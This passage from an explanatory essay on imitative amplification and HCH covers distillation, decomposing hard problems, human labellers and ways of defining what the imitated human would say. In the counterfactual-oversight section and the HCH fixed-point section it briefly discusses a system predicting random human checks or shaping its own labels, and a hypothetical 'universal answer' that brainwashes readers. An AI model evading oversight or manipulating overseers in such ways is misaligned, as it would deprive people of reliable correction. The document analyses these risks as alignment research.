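Distillation, the other half of the loop, aims to produce direct answers. Current language models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tried to train them to reach the same answers with less writing. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. They gave the teacher some or all of a chain of reasoning that it had already written. They gave the student only the problem and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. When the teacher had the entire chain, the student had to learn to give the solution straight away.

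The method worked well on primary-school mathematics problems. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 86 per cent without extended reasoning and 94 per cent with it. After training, it scored about 92 per cent while writing an eighth as much as the teacher. Skipping all the reasoning failed on graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A student trained to do this solved only 12 per cent of the problems, compared with 29 per cent for the untrained student and 92 per cent for the teacher. Students that skipped between 30 and 70 per cent of the reasoning did slightly better than the teacher.

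The experiment had no labeller, no subquestions and no repeated rounds with a stronger teacher. Kalwar and colleagues could also check the teacher's answers and trained only on problems it had solved correctly, an advantage that imitative amplification would lack on hard questions.

### Can hard problems be split into pieces?

All of these results bear on an old objection to amplification, that the parts of a hard problem often depend on one another. Wu and colleagues raised it about their own work. Their model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and it reported a proposal of marriage, although the wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A detail in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter. Love or resentment may build up through dozens of small remarks, none important enough to appear in a chapter summary. Wu and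 colleagues thought that a model which learned how to divide a book might avoid some of these mistakes, but might still miss feelings that build up gradually.

Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2018 that amplification requires less than the objection implies. A task need not be split efficiently or into independent pieces. The subanswers only have to help a little, because even a 10 per cent improvement gives the model something better to copy. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, a labeller could ask about usefulness, costs and risks, and then ask more detailed questions about each. The copies of the model can work one after another, so a later question can depend on an earlier answer. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests, which the copies would not have.

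This reply has some force against the book experiment, where a fixed program split the book. A labeller could ask in every chapter whether two characters were growing to resent each other and add up the evidence, but only if the labeller already suspected it. The objection is strongest for problems where the main difficulty is knowing which questions to ask.

A mathematical result also answers the claim that some problems cannot be split at all. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that any problem a computer can solve has a recursive decomposition in which each call needs room for little more than the problem itself. This is possible because what a memory cell contains at one moment of a calculation can be worked out from the answers to a few simple questions about the moment before. However, the number of levels may grow exponentially, and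 the same subquestions may recur many times. The theorem also starts from a known algorithm, so it gives a labeller no way to find a split for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Researchers trained a small language model to solve logic puzzles by trying one assumption at a time and handing the simplified puzzle to a fresh copy of itself. It solved 95 per cent of medium puzzles and 64 per cent of hard ones, although its training included no hard ones. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 49 per cent on the hard puzzles, where guessing would give 50. As in 2018, the decompositions came from an established algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about problems that lack one.

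Another reply is that the finished model may learn to treat a problem as a whole instead of working in pieces. This addresses what is lost by splitting a problem, but not the labellers' wrong answers. If every labeller's summary misses the growing resentment between two characters, even a model that can read the whole novel will learn to leave it out. The graph-colouring results suggest a further limit, since the student did not learn to do without a slow process even when trained on that process's correct answers.

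A model that learns to treat problems as a whole may also learn the wrong rule. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One kind saw all the working so far, and the other saw only the current subproblem. Both were almost perfect on calculations no longer than the longest in training. On calculations 2 to 2.5 times as long, the model that saw only the current subproblem was right 98.6 per cent of the time, while the model that saw all the working was right 10.6 per cent of the time. A model that saw all the working could learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the answer in the training examples.

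In imitative amplification, later rounds could correct some of these shortcuts, because H would answer longer questions and M would train on those answers. But a model that used a shortcut to match all of H's answers could still fail on questions harder than any H was given.

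## What do the human labellers have to provide?

In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program chose the subquestions, weighed the replies and decided when to answer. In the full method, a person has to do all of this, often for questions they could not answer alone.

### A single labelling task

The table shows an invented example. A town is thinking of replacing its 1,200 sodium street lamps with LED lamps, and the labeller has to say whether the town would recover the cost within five years.

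| Step | The labeller writes | The model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does it cost to buy and fit 1,200 LED street lamps? | About $480,000 |
| 2 | How much does a town save on electricity each year if it replaces 1,200 sodium street lamps with LED lamps? | About $72,000 |
| 3 | How much does a town save on maintenance each year if it replaces 1,200 sodium street lamps with LED lamps? | About $36,000 |
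| 4 | How long does an LED street lamp last? | About 15 years |
| 5 | Final answer: yes, in about four and a half years | |

A labeller who stopped after step 2 would have answered no, because five years of cheaper electricity save only $360,000. Savings on maintenance bring the total to $540,000, but neither of the first two replies mentions maintenance, so the labeller had to think of it. Step 4 prevents a different mistake, because lamps that failed after three years would never pay for themselves.

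The labeller also has to judge each reply. If the model had estimated the electricity saving at $7,200, or $6 a lamp, someone who pays electricity bills might have found that too low. They could then have asked about the power of each lamp, how many hours it is on and the price of electricity. Someone with no sense of what a plausible figure would be would have passed the error on.

Giving people an AI assistant may not be enough to make them good at this kind of checking. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people judged whether code was correct without running it. Those who had help from a model trained to point out bugs did better on average, but the results were too noisy to rule out chance.

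The subquestions in the table are long because each has to make sense on its own. M trains on subquestions as well as on the original question, and "How much would they save?" would be useless as a training question.

The human predictor, H′, also learns from the labeller's column. A labeller who already knew the answer and wrote it down at once would give M a good example but teach H′ nothing about how to split a question.

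### Writing, rating and amplified answering

Most labellers today do one of two simpler jobs, writing demonstrations or rating a model's answers. For InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write demonstrations and rank the model's outputs. Before releasing ChatGPT, the company hired hundreds of people to show an early version how to respond, rate its responses and correct its mistakes.

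People who write demonstrations need to know the answer or be able to find it, while raters only need to recognise which answer is better, which is usually easier. Leike therefore treated human demonstrations as the starting level for an AI that does alignment research. He expected that people could train a more capable system by evaluating its work, and a still more capable one if AI assistants helped them evaluate.

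Amplified answering combines the two jobs. The labeller has to write an answer, but can build it from replies that only need checking. This lets the labeller answer harder questions, but each example takes more work than in either simpler job. In the street-lamp example, the labeller wrote four subquestions and checked four replies to produce one line of training data for M. A rater could have chosen between "yes" and "no" in a few seconds, but there would have been less reason to trust the choice.

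### The market for expert answers

Companies that train AI have moved towards specialists as their models have improved. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine report on the industry, explains this shift by noting that only someone with medical training can tell whether a chatbot's medical advice is good. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. The recruits include journalists, and the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports that much of their work is editorial, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

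Mercor is one of the best-known recruiters, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, the company has tens of thousands of contractors and pays industry experts up to $200 an hour to fill in forms and write reports. Its co-founder, Brendan Foody, said that businesses do not want to hand over data that would let a model automate their work. AI laboratories therefore hire people who used to work at those businesses and know how the work is done.

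Less specialised work pays much less. Outlier, another company in this market, offers bilingual writers about $25 an hour, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers describe their own jobs. That is about an eighth of the top rate for a Mercor expert. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes a system that cuts wages to the bare minimum.

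Labelling can involve large numbers of people. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models (Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). That project had hundreds of contractors. Other projects can have more than ten thousand, according to an internal document that Cox obtained a week later (Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

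Human labellers could probably supply some of what imitative amplification needs, but their task would have to change, because an expert's finished report doesn't show which questions the expert asked or which replies they distrusted.

### Experts or crowdworkers?

Hubinger argued that the method could solve hard problems as long as a person can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. Hubinger added that this has to be true only of the people who supply the training data, not of an arbitrary, untrained person. Every person in the idealised tree is a copy of one of those people, so a company could look for a few who are unusually good at splitting questions and train them.

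This makes recruitment much easier, but even well-chosen labellers may be unable to split the hardest questions. Ought's film-review experiment did not test whether they can, since the people who split the arguments already knew the answers.

Hubinger's point also leaves open what a company should look for in a labeller. Knowledge of the subject would help a labeller notice a wrong reply. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which asks who would make a good judge of debates between AI systems, warns that expertise in a subject may be quite different from skill in weighing arguments about it. Expert political forecasters, for instance, may do worse than non-experts. In the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and a short course in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later.

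The article proposes a similar programme to find, train or assemble "superjudges". A company could try the same with people who decompose questions, although the article expects lessons from one method to carry over only partly to another. The company would need test questions that have known answers but are too hard to answer from memory. It would also have to check whether someone who decomposes engineering questions well can do the same for legal ones, because the skill may not transfer between subjects.

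Crowdworkers are easier to replace, but a changing workforce makes consistent data harder to get. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, records complaints including inadequate training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards. Hiring experts does not remove the problem. Futurism reported that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of labellers, then hired them back for a similar project. This would harm amplification more than ordinary labelling, because H′ has to learn one way of working from many people's records. Even stable, well-trained labellers will sometimes disagree.

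A company may not always know who is doing its labelling. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced a black market in accounts for labelling and survey platforms, including Outlier and Prolific. Someone who passes a screening test can sell their account to someone who has not taken the test, which undermines the careful selection that Hubinger's argument relies on.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

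With a fixed budget, a company has to choose between a few answers from experts and many from cheaper labellers. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on language tasks with two possible answers. They set a notional price of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a label from a small, less accurate model. They then trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and the good ones afterwards. These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three tasks:

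| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Cheap labels were right often enough to improve the model, but after a certain number, more of them added little. Beyond that point, money was better spent on correct labels. At the $257 budget, buying correct labels for the examples on which the model was least certain gave 79 per cent instead of 77, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The same approach would suit amplification: experts could answer the questions that are hardest for M and leave the rest to others.

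Larger models also needed fewer good labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 correct examples were enough to elicit most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but were not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92 per cent with ten examples. If the trend holds for the far stronger models of 2026, a small group of experts may be the better choice for many tasks.

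This may not carry over to amplification, for two reasons. First, Mallen and Belrose were drawing out knowledge that the models largely had already, while amplification is meant to produce answers that M could not have given. Second, each of their cheap labels affected only its own example. In amplification, a wrong answer can spread to later questions, so an error in a cheap label can spoil work that cost much more to produce.

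### Labellers who secretly use AI

A labeller paid by the task can earn more by pasting the question into a chatbot. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They estimated from the style of the 46 summaries that workers had used AI for 33 to 46 per cent of them. Records of the workers' typing and pasting supported the estimate.

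A follow-up the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found that about a third of workers did the same on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. In an experiment with 720 people, asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image that they could not copy cut the estimated rate from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Of the 31 workers whose AI use was revealed by the most reliable signs, only 11 admitted it.

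More recent figures for AI use vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific for using AI and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected none. These people were answering a survey, and each group had only about 50 members, so the rates may not apply to screened contractors at an AI company. But the gap suggests that where a company recruits its labellers greatly affects how many of them use AI.

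Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had gathered free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from AI, and most of the 44 had expected this. More than half removed the suspect answers, but 13.6 per cent kept them in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

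Contractors for the AI laboratories also use AI to do their work, although nobody has published a rate. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. In September 2026, one contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Another trainer, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training.

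Catching labellers who use AI is difficult. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. They look for repetitive words, telltale punctuation and very fast work. Speed may be a poor clue, because the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though that difference could be chance. Outlier's writers also told the Data Workers' Inquiry that they risked being accused of cheating when text they had written themselves seemed too good for a human.

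Measures to stop workers using AI can make the data worse in other ways. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but stayed above 27.5 per cent, and 29.4 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In the 2023 experiment, workers who obeyed a direct request to avoid AI wrote summaries that kept less of the essential information.

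### Secret help and recorded help

It may seem odd for a company to forbid AI help when amplification depends on it. Veselovsky and colleagues warned against treating all AI use as cheating. The summaries they attributed to AI kept 40 per cent of the important keywords, compared with 31 per cent for the human ones, although the AI summaries were also much more alike. A developer who wanted only good summaries might prefer the AI ones.

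Secret help is a problem for amplification because it changes what M learns to copy. Suppose a share s of labellers paste each question into M and submit its answer, while the others use M properly and always get the right answer. If M copies this mixture perfectly, each round multiplies its error rate by s. With s at 30 per cent, an error rate of 50 per cent falls to 15 per cent after one round and 4.5 per cent after two. The lazy labellers slow the training but do not stop it, unless every labeller is lazy. This is why Hubinger could suggest letting M stand in for the labeller on some questions.

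Now suppose that the lazy labellers use a different chatbot, which gets 20 per cent of these questions wrong. M's error rate settles at 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, because the outside chatbot does not improve along with M. M now partly imitates another company's model. If that model has a consistent bias, M will learn it, and the developers will believe that the bias came from their labellers.

Secret help also makes the transcripts inaccurate. With an accurate transcript, developers can trace a bad answer to a bad reply or a bad decision. When a labeller pastes in a chatbot's answer, the transcript wrongly suggests that the labeller needed no subquestions. H′ would learn from such transcripts to guess instead of decomposing the question.

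Amplification would make this cheating harder to detect, because an honest answer may contain whole sentences from M. Reviewers could no longer treat AI-like style or frequent pasting as signs of cheating. They would have to compare each final answer with the recorded replies and find the source of any material that is in neither the question nor the replies. Sometimes the source would be the labeller's own knowledge, which the developers are paying for.

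## What does "what the human would do" mean?

Labellers answer only a small share of the questions that a model will meet. On all the others, the model should answer as a labeller would have, and that phrase leaves a good deal open. Take the question of whether a town would recover the cost of new LED street lamps within five years. "What the labeller would say" could mean any combination of these:

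| Left open | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A lighting engineer | A crowdworker |
| Their knowledge | Electricity prices when they were trained | Electricity prices today |
| Their time | 15 minutes | A week |
| Their tools | A calculator | The town's accounts |
| Their beliefs about the situation | This is a practice question | The town will act on my answer |
| The model they consult | Last month's version | The finished version |

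Any of these choices could change the answer. A sharp fall in electricity prices might lengthen the payback period from four and a half years to six. Someone who thinks the town is about to spend $480,000 based on their advice might look for costs they would otherwise ignore.

Christiano's definition of HCH settles only some of this. In an early version, he described a machine that imitates "what the human would do if asked that question", and only then gave the human a machine too. The later version, which calls the human Hugh, includes the machine from the start. In a comment on that version, Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time. Time also has to stop for each person while the people below them work. Richard_Kennaway asked in another comment whether a Hugh far down the tree knows how far down he is. The definition doesn't specify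 this, although a Hugh who thought he was at the bottom would probably try to answer without help.

Christiano distinguished HCHᴾ, in which the person consults a real predictor, P, from "P's prediction of HCH", which is a guess about people who consult a perfect machine. He expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to build. Developers can give a person access to P and record what happens, which they can't do with HCH.

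### The person at the remote control

A person can't be in the position of a computer program, so in *Against mimicry* Christiano imagines the user operating the AI by remote control. The user remains an ordinary person with their own interests, but has to act through the same outputs as the AI, such as typed text or commands to a motor. Developers can then answer "What would you do in the AI's situation?" by testing what a person at the controls would do.

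The person at the controls may still notice things that the AI cannot. Christiano expected prediction to handle this difference, because the AI can predict the person's behaviour from whatever readings it has. This gives the AI a well-defined target, but possibly a bad one. Suppose a person steers a delivery vehicle through a junction and stops only when they hear a siren, which happens one time in 20. A model with a camera but no microphone sees the same picture every time, so its best prediction is a 5 per cent chance of stopping. If it acts on that prediction, it will stop at random 5 per cent of the time and drive through 95 per cent of the sirens, which no driver would choose to do.

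Developers can avoid the problem by giving the labeller only what the model receives. This is fairly easy when both get the same written question. But a labeller also knows today's date, has read the news and may remember the previous question. If any of this information affects the answers, the model will have to predict them without it.

### Asking a person at random

Developers can give "would" a more definite meaning by occasionally asking a person to decide. Christiano described this arrangement, called counterfactual oversight, in the Arbital post *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs a human decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, for instance 0.001 per cent. If the coin lands heads, a person considers the case and replies. In either case, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin landed heads.

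The system predicts what a person would say if asked, and sometimes the person really is asked, so the criterion is less vague than a pure hypothetical. The person is whoever is on duty, with the knowledge and tools they have that day. Their reply may arrive after the system has acted, so the system might decide in seconds by predicting what the person would conclude after hours of thought. Christiano noted that a powerful enough predictor might not need anyone to be asked, and might predict what a particular person would say if they had been trained for the job. Developers would then be unable to check the prediction.

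*Human in counterfactual loop* gives two reasons for not reducing the probability of consulting a person to zero. People who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and the system needs data. The first reason matters little if one person oversees thousands of machines and reviews a few decisions a day. The second depends on how well the system understands people. A capable predictor doesn't need recorded examples of dropped boxes to infer that someone who said "be careful with those boxes" would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

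In a companion post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano presented the method as a strict form of ordinary good practice. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a model and then release it to handle cases that may differ from those examples. Under counterfactual oversight, they label a random sample of the cases the released system receives, and keep training on them. The coin flip that selects a case for labelling comes after the system has produced its output. As long as the system cannot predict the flip, the sampled cases differ from the others only by chance, and good average performance on a large enough sample implies good average performance overall. The procedure also determines the question distribution, D, because the training questions are a random sample of the real ones.

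An average is a poor guide to rare cases. A system that makes a million decisions a day, with a 0.001 per cent chance of consulting a person on each, does so about ten times a day. A situation that arises once in a million decisions would come up daily, but the system would consult a person about it only about once in 274 years. Developers could have the system consult people more often when the stakes look high, and give those cases less weight in training to keep the average right. This works only if unusual cases can be recognised in advance.

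Changing conditions are a smaller problem, because training never stops and the system can learn from cases that reflect the change. It may even predict how a person would respond to new circumstances. But *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post on a closely related design, warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts.

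The same post also requires the person to produce the label without any influence from the system's output, because otherwise the system could make its predictions come true. Amplification can't fully meet this condition. In ordinary counterfactual oversight, developers can hide the output until the person has replied. In Amp(M), they can hide M's answer to the original question, but M's replies to subquestions are meant to influence the person. Keeping labels independent of predictions can be hard even without amplification. A commenter pointed out that if several groups run such systems, each group's labels may depend on the other groups' published predictions.

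Random consultation also produces answers to questions that nobody can understand. If the coin lands heads when the question is about a million-line computer program, the person will reply with something, perhaps a guess or "I don't know", and the system will learn to predict that reply. Even a perfect prediction could be worthless as an answer. Amplification is supposed to help by letting the person consult M, but then what the person would say depends on M.

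### When labellers disagree

"The human" in a large labelling project may be hundreds of people. Suppose they are assessing a town's building plans, and 60 per cent of them would ignore benefits that arrive more than 20 years from now (answer A), while 40 per cent would count them (answer B). The same choice comes up at ten nodes of the tree, one for each part of the plans. A model that has copied the pool of labellers perfectly, and that samples its answer independently at each node, will choose A every time with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and B every time with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 per cent. In more than 99 per cent of trees, the total will mix figures that ignore the later benefits with figures that count them, and neither group would accept it.

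The model could instead give the most likely answer at every node. The total would be consistent, but it would always follow A and ignore the 40 per cent of labellers who follow B. A better option is to pick one labeller at random at the top of the tree and imitate that person all the way down. About 60 per cent of trees would follow A throughout, and 40 per cent would follow B. To do this, developers would have to record who gave each answer and collect enough answers from each person to tell whether that person follows A or B.

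Even a single node may involve several people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* reviews ways of building long pieces of thinking out of 15-minute tasks. Waiting for replies would use up a worker's 15 minutes, so Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a new worker take over after each reply. The new worker gets the previous worker's notes but not their unwritten thoughts. If the two belong to different camps, the principle could change halfway through an answer.

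Labellers often disagree. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three people each chose one of four labels for every item. All three agreed on 39.18 per cent of items, two agreed on 52.54 per cent, and all three differed on 8.29 per cent. Full agreement was far more common than the 6.25 per cent that guessing would produce. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

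Hiring experts does not remove the disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons between pairs of model answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of the comparisons. In the 2,885 cases where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still gave different verdicts 23.6 per cent of the time, and preferred opposite answers 9.2 per cent of the time. These were probably the easier cases, so Jha treats 9.2 per cent as a minimum.

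When Jha used the verdicts to rank six models, the experts and the crowdworkers produced the same ranking, because most of their differences cancelled out in the averages. Differences are less likely to cancel out in amplification, since M learns from individual answers and later answers build on them. A developer also can't assume a language model will be neutral between the groups. Three models that Jha used as judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

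Adding more labellers would give a more precise measure of how they disagree, but it would not necessarily resolve the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and that random error could not account for all of it.

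All these people were choosing between labels, and people who write their own answers and subquestions have more ways to differ. A group could instead deliberate and agree on a single reply. Christiano suggested that even a democracy could fill the human's role in counterfactual oversight, because the reply is allowed to take a long time. Each example would take far more work, but the model would be copying one decision procedure instead of a mixture of people.

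### When several machines fit the definition

Even if developers settle on one labeller, Hugh, and fix his knowledge, time and tools, HCH may still be ambiguous, because its defining equation, M = Amp(M), can have more than one solution.

Let p be the probability that the machine answers yes to a question, and suppose Hugh asks the machine the same question before he answers.

- If Hugh repeats the machine's answer, the equation is p = p. Every value of p is a solution, so a machine that always answers yes fits the definition as well as one that always answers no.
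- If Hugh gives the opposite answer, the equation is p = 1 − p. The only solution is p = ½, a machine that answers at random.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies the same puzzle for computer programs. Its oracle answers questions about what a program will output, even when the program consults the oracle. A program that asks about its own output and then does the opposite creates a version of the liar paradox. The oracle avoids this by choosing between the two answers at random with equal probability. The paper proves that a consistent oracle always exists.

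They also showed that there can be several reflective oracles. If programs use the oracle to play a game against one another, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, and every equilibrium can be reached with some oracle. For example, two drivers who each want to match the other might both keep left under one oracle and both keep right under another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) still lists the uniqueness of reflective oracles as a question for further research. It also describes the assumption that all players share one oracle as hard to justify. Amplification avoids the second problem because everyone consults the same M, but it may still have several solutions.

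Some solutions could be harmful. In the comments on Paul Christiano's post, the user cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always gave this answer would fit the definition of HCH, because Hugh would read it and repeat it. cousin_it also imagined a machine that held an irrational belief and claimed to have a proof of it that it could not communicate, and asked whether an approximation of HCH would arrive at the right solution. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions if the chain of questions need not end. He wrote that if one of them is bad, developers have to do some work to rule it out and should not count on the method to find the right one.

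The training loop does select a solution, but not always for a good reason. If Hugh repeats the model's answer and the starting model answers yes 90 per cent of the time, every later model will do the same. If Hugh gives the opposite answer, perfect copying makes the probability of yes alternate between 90 and 10 per cent. Smaller steps would make it converge to 50 per cent. If each round moves M only a tenth of the way towards Hugh's answers, its distance from 50 per cent shrinks by a fifth per round.

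A little independent work can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose Hugh repeats the machine's answer nine times in ten and otherwise works the question out himself, arriving at yes with probability q. Then p = 0.9p + 0.1q, and the only solution is p = q, so p is determined by Hugh's own work. The second candidate removed the ambiguity in the 2018 shortest-path task, where H asked M the same question it was trying to answer. cousin_it's universal answer would remove this safeguard, since anyone who reads it stops doing independent work.

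A shrinking budget of questions is a more general remedy. In Ought's scheme, each question comes with a maximum number of further calls, which the person divides among the subquestions. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget has no bound. A person with a budget of zero has to answer alone, which fixes the answers at that level. Someone with a budget of one can consult only a person with a budget of zero, so their answers are fixed too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. If Hugh would answer yes on his own, the two cases now come out like this:

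| What Hugh does | No budget limit | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the machine's answer | Any answer fits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the opposite answer | Only 50/50 fits | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Each entry in the budget columns is unique, though not necessarily sensible. The answer in the last row depends on whether the budget is odd or even, so increasing the budget will not settle it. Each question to M would also have to include the remaining budget, so developers would need training examples at many budget levels.

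The limit has to apply to every call. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a program that gives itself exponentially more time whenever it consults the oracle, until it can simulate any program. The paper proposes capping the whole chain of calls. For HCH, the budget also has to shrink at every step, because if Hugh could pass on his full budget, the original problem would remain.

### A human who had learnt what the model knows

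A model may have learnt things that no labeller knows. If it answers as the labeller would, it will leave those things out. One proposed solution is to change which human it imitates. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, describes in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* how a model might answer as a person would if they had learnt from all the model's data.

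Her example is a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The developers want to label a second collection, in which some huskies are on grass, but their labellers don't know the breeds. A model trained on the first collection might learn to label any picture with a lot of white in the lower half as a husky. A person would find that rule absurd and prefer "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", although both rules fit the first collection equally well.

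Imitative generalisation uses this human sense of what is plausible to choose between rules. The procedure searches for a set of written instructions, z, with the highest score:

score(z) = ln P(z) + Σ ln P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone following the instructions would give photograph x its correct label, y, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. Asking people for these probabilities directly would be unreasonable, so developers would ask them to compare pairs of options, and would train models to predict their judgements.

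Suppose there are 50 photographs, and people using either rule give each correct label a probability of 0.9. The second term is then 50 × ln 0.9, or −5.3, for both rules. If people give the wolf-like rule a prior probability of one in 100 and the white-pixel rule one in 100,000, the totals are −9.9 and −16.8, so the wolf-like rule is chosen. Labellers then apply its instructions to a sample of the second collection, and a model learns to copy the labellers. Because the sample comes from the same photographs that the model will have to label, the labellers extrapolate from snow to grass, using the instructions, and the model never has to.

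This improves on asking uninformed labellers, and it follows the logic of Bayesian updating, in which a person revises their beliefs in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. Evidence can also overcome human prejudice, because the second term grows with every example while the first stays the same. But the result still depends on whose sense of plausibility the developers use and how long people have to study the instructions.

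The main difficulty is that z has to hold everything the model could learn in a form that people can understand. Even for dogs, written descriptions may work less well than examples. It is much less clear how anyone would write instructions that let a person predict how a protein folds. A complete text might also be too long for anyone to read, though Barnes hopes amplification could help people find the parts they need.

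Barnes also considers making z a neural network with notes on what each part does. A labeller could then rely on a component marked "dog ears" without knowing how it works. The notes might be wrong, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the original photographs perfectly. A person might notice that the "husky" detector ignores ears, tails and fur, but only if they understand the network well enough. Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

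### Writing the person into a formula

Other researchers want a definition that can be applied without further judgement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists "something to align to" among the ingredients of its research plan, meaning a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, even if the function is too slow to use.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is an attempt to define such a function through a person's answers. Before the AI starts work, a user receives a file of random text, thinks for a fixed period such as a day, and saves a reply. The AI's goal then depends on what the user would have replied if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, express this in mathematics, roughly as follows:

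1. Consider every universe that a computer could in principle simulate, giving more weight to those with simpler descriptions.
2. In each one, look for short, fast programs that can find the question file in the state of the world and replace it with another of the same length.
3. Insert the new question and follow the laws of physics forward.
4. Find the user's reply by a long signature attached to it.
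5. Read the reply as a formula that scores actions, and combine the formulas from all the universes according to their weights.

The AI could not do this calculation and would have to guess which action scores highest. To help it identify our universe, the developers would supply large files of observations, perhaps including a copy of Wikipedia. QACI therefore specifies a goal for an AI to pursue, whereas imitative amplification gives a model answers to copy.

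QACI specifies most of what the table of readings left open. The person is one user on one day, with the knowledge, tools and time they had then, and they consult no AI because the AI has not started. Their beliefs are harder to specify. The real file contained random text, so a user who found a readable question in it could work out that their situation was hypothetical. The self-reference problem can also recur. If the user could reply with a formula meaning "the opposite of my answer to this question", the formula would have no consistent value, like the yes-or-no answer that Hugh reverses.

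Several parts of the mathematics are still placeholders. For example, the signature has to come from a function that the developers can compute but the AI can't, however intelligent it is. Leake and Persson suggest that the function might require a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers, but they don't supply one. They also mark their rule for combining the scores as tentative.

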